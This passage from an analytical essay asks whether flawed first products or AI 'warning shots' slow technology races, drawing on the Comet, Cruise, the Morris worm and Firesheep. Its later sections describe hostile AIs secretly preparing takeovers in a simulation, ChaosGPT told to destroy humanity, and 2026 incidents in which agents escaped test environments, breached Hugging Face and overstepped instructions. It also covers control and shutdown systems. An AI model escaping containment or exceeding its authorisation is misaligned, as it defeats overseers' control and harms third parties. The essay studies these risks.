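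The finding in the title came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after their predictions had failed. People showed a stronger tendency to follow their opponent. Those who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe choice next if their opponent had just made one. This effect was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

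The experiment gives stronger evidence that risk-taking spreads between players than that players who are behind take more risks. When both players had just made safe choices, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to an unsafe one, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were no more cautious when they were ahead, and in simpler analyses, players who were further ahead were slightly less cautious overall.

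If people copy a rival's caution as well as its haste, a leader that slows down might lead others to slow down too. The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers never made one player slow down to see what the other would do. The participants were also playing for only a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A company deciding whether to pause has more at stake and more time to think, and its mistakes can also harm its rivals.

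### What companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company will hold back for safety. An earlier version included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The arithmetic of leads partly supports the new rule, because a company that is level with its nearest rival can't delay the frontier by stopping alone, unless the rival depends on it or chooses to follow. But if every company adopted the rule, nobody would pause in a close race, even if they would all prefer to. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the companies would be in the racing equilibrium in cases where pacing was also possible. A promise to pause if the others do would be little worse for a company than Anthropic's rule, and would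 give its rivals a reason to stop.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved closer to that position in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

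The commitment to evaluators addresses hidden progress but doesn't limit each company's speed, so it will slow the race only if the companies would slow down once they trusted each other. The companies had also paused some work that year after accidents, but pausing to fix a particular fault needn't lead to slower work afterwards.

Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. The model gives some reason for suspicion, since its firms pace only when it is in their interest. A company's support for pacing therefore doesn't show that the public would benefit, although the company's and the public's interests can coincide when the danger is high.

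Even if all the leading American companies slowed down together, they could delay the frontier only by their joint lead over the nearest developer that refused to join. Tom's Hardware put the Chinese lag at three to six months, so without China's agreement the companies might gain about that much time, or more if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on this problem, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing AI development would need.

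## How a flawed first version changes the race

Leaders also lose time by accident. Suppose the scanner team releases a scanner that finds real security holes, but a bug in it crashes the patient record systems of eleven hospitals in the first month. The team has to stop and repair it. Rivals, customers and the government also react to the crashes, which can speed up or slow down the technology's development.

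### Four effects

The release proves that such a scanner is possible. Investors who refused to fund an attempt may change their minds, and engineers know they aren't wasting their time. This speeds rivals up, though less than a reliable scanner would, because some people will conclude from the crashes that the idea doesn't work.

Rivals also learn from the crashes which mistake to avoid, without having to make it themselves. This helps them catch up and may make their own scanners safer.

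Hospitals may decide that no company's scanner is safe. If this distrust spreads, sales and investment fall across the field and everyone slows down.

The crashes may also alarm the public and the authorities. A government might require testing before release, which would slow developers. Hospitals might improve their backups. That wouldn't slow development, but it would protect the hospitals better when stronger scanners arrive.

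Suppose a rival needs 24 months to build a scanner. Seeing that the first team's scanner works saves it five months, and knowing about that scanner's bug saves three more, which leaves 16 months of work. If investors blame only the first team for the bug, the rival finishes eight months early. If they become nervous and cut the rival's budget, so that the work takes 22 months, it finishes only two months early. How much a flawed first version speeds up a rival therefore depends largely on whether people blame the company or the technology.

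### The Comet

In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline BOAC grounded its Comets, made dozens of changes to them without knowing the cause of the crash, and resumed flights in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's permission to fly.

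Investigators put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, counting the ones the aircraft had made in service. The repeated changes in pressure had slowly cracked the metal near the corner of a window, a process called fatigue.

De Havilland had tested for fatigue. A section of cabin had survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles, while the aircraft lost near Elba had made only 1,290 flights. But engineers had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure, which unintentionally strengthened the metal around the windows and made the fatigue result misleading.

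A public inquiry explained all this, so competitors didn't have to discover it themselves. De Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, recalled that people from American manufacturers had told him privately that the same thing would otherwise have happened to them. Boeing gave its jet airliner, the 707, a thicker skin and reinforcement to stop cracks from spreading.

The Comet's effect as proof that big jets could work came earlier and was probably smaller. Boeing's president had watched a Comet fly at an air show in 1950, and his board approved a jet prototype in April 1952, just before the Comet entered service. But Boeing already knew that big jets could fly, because it was building large jet bombers. It may have learned more from the Comet about whether airlines would want them.

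Airlines still trusted jets enough to buy them after the Comet crashes. In October 1955, eight months after the inquiry reported, Pan Am ordered 45 jets from the American rivals Boeing and Douglas. The Soviet Union began flying its own jet airliner in 1956. Buyers could see the fault as the Comet's rather than one shared by all jets, because investigators had found the cause and manufacturers knew how to avoid it.

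De Havilland's redesigned Comet didn't enter transatlantic service until October 1958, three weeks before Pan Am's 707, which carried about twice as many passengers. De Havilland built 114 Comets in all, compared with more than 800 Boeing 707s. The 707 might have outsold the Comet anyway, since the early Comet was small and had a short range. But because of the crashes, de Havilland lost more than four years in which it might have sold Comets and developed a larger plane.

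### Cruise and Waymo

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Whether Cruise was a first mover depends on how one defines the market, because Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the type of collision, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

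Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. The department said Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the car dragged the woman, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, changed the software in 950 cars, and lost its chief executive. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the accident was not the only reason.

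The department did not suspend Waymo's permits. Waymo was selling more than 150,000 rides a week by late 2024 and more than 250,000 by April 2025.

The accident did no obvious damage to trust in self-driving cars as a whole. In surveys by the American motoring organisation AAA, 68% of drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023, 66% in early 2024, after the accident, and 61% in early 2025. Fear had risen in 2018, from 63% to 73%, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. One difference may be that by 2023 people in two cities could ride in a competitor's cars and judge for themselves.

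The two cases helped rivals in different ways. Every company building jets needed to know what had destroyed the Comets. Waymo may have learned little about engineering from Cruise's accident, since the clearest lesson was to tell the regulator everything. Waymo gained mostly because it had one less competitor. An accident like Cruise's can change who leads without much effect on how fast the technology develops.

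In both cases the flaw was expensive for the company responsible, but its competitors carried on. This is evidence against the hope that a flawed first version will slow a race.

### The Morris worm

A flaw may still be useful if it alarms people into protecting themselves. Computer security offers two well-documented cases, one accidental and one deliberate.

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He apparently wanted it to spread across the internet unnoticed. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but an administrator could have stopped it by faking the answer, so Morris made it ignore the answer one time in seven.

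Morris set the worm to copy itself onto an already infected machine one time in seven, which was far too often. A machine that the worm tried to enter 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, and machines slowed down until nobody could use them. If Morris had chosen one time in 7,000, the worm might have stayed hidden for much longer.

People at the time estimated that the Morris worm reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet, though this was little more than a guess. It didn't destroy any files. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took it apart and circulated repairs within days. A friend of Morris's had sent an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but the message arrived late because the worm had disrupted the network that carried it.

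Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency funded the first Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. The team gave administrators somewhere to report attacks and get help. Other countries later set up their own teams.

The Morris worm led people to organise their response to attacks, but programmers kept making the kinds of mistake it had exploited. In 2001 another worm, Code Red, used a similar mistake to infect about 359,000 computers in less than a day.

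### Firesheep

In 2010, many websites encrypted a user's password at login but nothing afterwards, so another person on the same open wireless network could take over the user's account. Experts had known this for years, and tools for doing it already existed. That October, Eric Butler, a programmer in Seattle, released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that made such takeovers easy enough for almost anyone. He wanted to cause alarm, and said he hoped to push websites into encrypting everything. People downloaded Firesheep more than 100,000 times in about a day.

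Facebook offered full encryption as an option in January 2011, and Twitter did the same in March. Firesheep was only part of the reason. Google had already encrypted Gmail by default at the start of 2010, and Facebook was also responding to the theft of users' passwords in Tunisia. Facebook didn't make encryption the default for all users until 2013, and many small websites waited until the necessary certificates became available for free at the end of 2015.

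In the meantime, anyone in a café could use Firesheep on the people at the next table. Those people bore the risk, but only the websites could fix the problem.

### What the responses needed

Alarm led to repairs in these cases partly because people knew a fix or could find one, somebody was able to apply it, and the damage was limited enough to leave time to do so. These conditions mostly didn't hold for DeepNude, the app for making fake nude images, which the table also includes.

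| Case | Was there a fix? | Who could apply it? | Damage before the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Found within months | Aircraft makers | 56 deaths in the two crashes of 1954 |
| Cruise | Yes, a software change | Cruise | One serious injury |
| Morris worm | Found within days | Computer administrators | Lost work, but no destroyed files |
| Firesheep | Known for years | Websites | An unknown number of hijacked accounts |
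| DeepNude | None | Nobody could recall the copies | Lasting humiliation for many women |

The response was slower when more people had to act. One government could ground the Comet in a day, but encrypting the web took millions of separate decisions. The people able to apply the fix also needed a reason to do it. Firesheep's publicity gave Facebook a reason to encrypt its site, while a small website without that publicity could ignore the problem.

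The scanner team could reasonably expect a buggy scanner to alarm hospitals. But if most hospitals run old software that its maker no longer fixes, they could do little in response to the warning.

### Whether incompetent AI gives a useful warning

Some writers on AI risk hope for a "warning shot", in which a badly made AI fails at something dangerous before a competent one succeeds. One online essay named this idea the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a video game player who charges into battle before his team is ready and gets everyone killed. By this principle, if many AI systems were secretly planning to seize power, the most overconfident would move first and expose the others.

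The essay illustrates this with a simulation in which 1,000 hostile AIs would each need ten years of preparation to have a good chance of success. Each AI estimates the time it needs, with a random error that has a standard deviation of two years. Most estimates are roughly right, but the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, on average about six and a half years too soon. With ten AIs, the first attack comes about three years too soon, and with three, less than two.

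The mathematics is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, where the most optimistic of several teams decides for all of them. Here, though, the most optimistic team's error helps the others by exposing the danger early.

The result depends on the AIs making different mistakes, but many may be copies of one model or products of similar training. If three quarters of the variation in their errors were shared, the first of the thousand would attack only about three years too soon. A thousand AIs from a few companies may therefore give much less warning than they did in the simulation.

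How fast AI improves also matters. In another version of the simulation, developers release better AIs over five years, and the time an AI needs to prepare falls from ten years to one. The first attack typically comes in less than two years, from an early model that has badly underestimated the task. If the first AIs would instead need 100 years and the last only one, the early models are still preparing when a competent successor attacks. If the first AIs need only 70 years, a premature attack comes first again.

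Weak AIs would also need a reason to attack when they would probably fail. One suggested reason is that they have little time, because developers discard old models and newer ones may have different goals. A system that cared enormously about success might act on a very small chance of it, while a cautious one might wait or never try.

The essay considers misuse and accidents as well as hostile AI. Criminals would probably use unreliable AI to attempt thefts or local coups long before anybody could use it to threaten the world. A well-meaning AI could cause a disaster by mistake, such as by sending a dangerous virus to the wrong laboratory. An accident might frighten the public as much as a rebellion would, but people could respond only to the accident itself, for example by tightening the rules for mailing viruses.

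#### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

In the spring of 2023, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT, a program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 model pursue a goal by repeatedly choosing its own next step. Its release showed how people would react to an incompetent agent. AutoGPT was bad at most tasks and tended to wander off the subject or get stuck in a loop, but it quickly became the most popular project on GitHub.

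Somebody soon used Auto-GPT to create ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, ChaosGPT ran a few Google searches, identified an old Soviet nuclear bomb as the most destructive weapon available, and posted a tweet about it. It lacked both the intelligence and the equipment to do anything worse. The newsletter still concluded that once an AI can cause severe harm, only one person needs to ask it to.

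Online reactions to these agents were divided. One person thought ChaosGPT would do immense good by making people aware of the danger. Another said the feeble results made him less worried about GPT-4. A third complained that telling an AI to hurt people and laughing when it failed had become a joke.

ChaosGPT's failure to destroy humanity should probably not have changed anyone's mind much about whether later agents would be dangerous, because an agent built on GPT-4 was going to fail either way. The fact that somebody had given it that goal within weeks was better evidence, because it showed that someone would soon try to use a capable agent maliciously.

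Some people welcomed AutoGPT because they thought society should encounter agents while the agents were still weak. They said people would obviously build agents anyway, so it was better to start at once. A critic replied that AutoGPT itself was the main evidence that people would build them anyway, and that hardly anyone had seriously tried to persuade developers to hold back.

Another hope was that an early agent would do something frightening and OpenAI would stop it by cutting off its access to GPT-4. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off an agent's access to it, so the same kind of failure could do more damage before anyone stopped it.

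#### Complacency and patches

Critics of the warning-shot argument worry that harmless failures teach people to expect later failures to be harmless too. The essay responds that one clumsy attack might reassure people, but a series of attacks, each stronger than the last, would not. This seems plausible if the attacks get worse slowly and people recognise them as the same problem. People may never see the pattern if each attack looks like a separate accident.

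Developers may also repair each failure without fixing its cause. In 2023 one programmer proposed a kill switch for AutoGPT, and another commenter expected public pressure to make people add safeguards after each accident. Such repairs are useful, but they fix the failures that are easiest to notice. Suppose an agent has 100 ways of going wrong, and 60 of them show up while it is weak. If developers fix all 60, accidents may almost stop and the agent will look safe, but the other 40 will appear only when it is strong enough to do real harm.

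Fixing failures one by one works better when each fix also applies to later versions. Boeing's remedy for metal fatigue, for example, would protect any aircraft with a pressurised cabin, but nobody yet has an equally general way to keep an AI agent within its instructions.

### The breaches of 2026

The dispute became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during internal tests of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and says that many other companies' models will soon have comparable abilities. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have.

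These agents were far more capable than AutoGPT, but they were flawed because they didn't reliably do what their makers wanted. They were also prototypes, so the public got the warning without anyone releasing the main model responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier, smaller signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. By OpenAI's account, one team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. They repaired the faults they had found and restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

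This supports critics' claim that developers patch failures one by one. The people who had the information and the people who could have stopped the tests were in different parts of the company.

#### What the companies did

OpenAI responded more strongly to the breach of an outside company. It quarantined the model responsible, delayed training, and promised better isolation and monitoring. It halted training again in late September, after a configuration mistake let a model in training reach the internet. OpenAI announced this halt hours after disclosing other incidents, in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

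The second pause was short. Training resumed on 1 October, about six days after the announcement, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping its models. Every research task now needs this system's permission before a model can produce an answer. A second model monitors the training of advanced models and can trigger a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models it covers stop working until it recovers. OpenAI told the publication that monitoring had caught the September incident. In July, eight days passed between the agents' first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to discover it.

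OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised tasks. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new models mainly for professional work, with better results at lower cost.

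Outsiders can't easily tell how much safer GPT-6.2 is than the version OpenAI shelved. If OpenAI fixed the problem, shelving that version was a success for caution. Either way, the product was delayed by less than two months, and Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still competing fiercely for business customers.

The breaches seem to have done little damage to investors' and customers' trust. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it has put off going public until next year. In early December, OpenAI agreed to give more developers and businesses access to its Astra models through SpaceX's coding tool. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the agreement includes stronger protections on how people may use the models.

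#### What governments did

In September, six companies signed the White House accord. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. The accord is voluntary, so it depends on companies that are still racing one another.

Congress has been slower. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

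In late November the bill was still in committee. It covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test and mainly involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as introduced might not apply to the event that prompted it.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company has disclosed publicly. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that the company ignored or missed earlier signs. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it was cooperating with Bonta's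 office.

In an exit poll from November's congressional elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The question did not separate fear of rogue agents from annoyance about electricity bills. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and have promised investigations, but Lau and colleagues think it is unclear what form any action will take. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects them to struggle, because Congress works slowly and Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry.

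#### How much the warning has achieved

Both sides of the warning dispute can find support in these events. Within months, the alarm led to pauses, better monitoring and a shelved release. As of early December, though, there was still no binding federal limit on the pace of development, and the companies kept launching stronger models.

The conditions for a useful warning were only partly met. The damage was limited, and companies acted fastest to improve the isolation of their models, which they knew how to do and could do themselves. But they don't know how to make an agent reliably respect its limits, and none of them can install a Control Room on an open-weight model that somebody else is running.

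It is also too early to call the public response a failure. The Morris worm led to the first CERT within weeks, but Facebook took almost three years after Firesheep to make encryption standard, and a new law can easily take that long. Such a delay could be a bigger problem with AI, which may change a great deal in three years, whereas the web's security problem changed little between 2010 and 2013.

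### Flaws that somebody adds on purpose

If an accident can serve as a warning, a team might consider causing one. It could release a scanner with a hidden bug, hoping the crashes would frighten hospitals into repairing their software and discourage investors from backing the technology.

The planted bug probably wouldn't delay a rival for long. In the earlier example, the nearest rival needed two years to build a scanner alone and four months to copy one. Suppose finding and removing the bug takes another two weeks. The rival then has a working scanner after four and a half months, nineteen and a half months sooner than if the team had released nothing. Copiers have a strong reason to remove a flaw that annoys their customers, and people already remove safety training from open-weight AI models, even though the makers wanted to keep it.

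The harm would fall mostly on people who hadn't agreed to be part of a demonstration, such as patients whose records vanish, and the team can't know in advance how bad it will be. Morris didn't expect his worm to bring machines to a halt, but a court still convicted him of a crime in 1990. Accidents also harm people without their consent, but a team that has an accident can at least say it was trying to prevent one.

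Planting a flaw could also spoil the warning. If people found out, they would have reason to blame the team and stop worrying about scanners. They might also suspect that the next real accident was staged.

Making a product weak on purpose raises fewer of these objections. A scanner that can examine only one program a week doesn't damage anyone's records. A competitor may still copy it and make it faster, just as they might fix a bug, but people can learn from the slow version without anyone being hurt.

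Researchers can also demonstrate a danger without releasing a product. In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep on a highway, driven by a journalist who had agreed to the experiment. They had told Fiat Chrysler about the flaw months earlier and kept part of their method secret. Within days of the journalist's article, the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Critics objected that the other drivers on the highway hadn't agreed to the experiment, and using a closed track would have met that objection.

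The scanner team could build a copy of a hospital's network, with invented patient records, and break into it while the hospital's staff watched. Rivals would still learn that such a scanner was possible, but they wouldn't have one to take apart. No real patient would lose any records.
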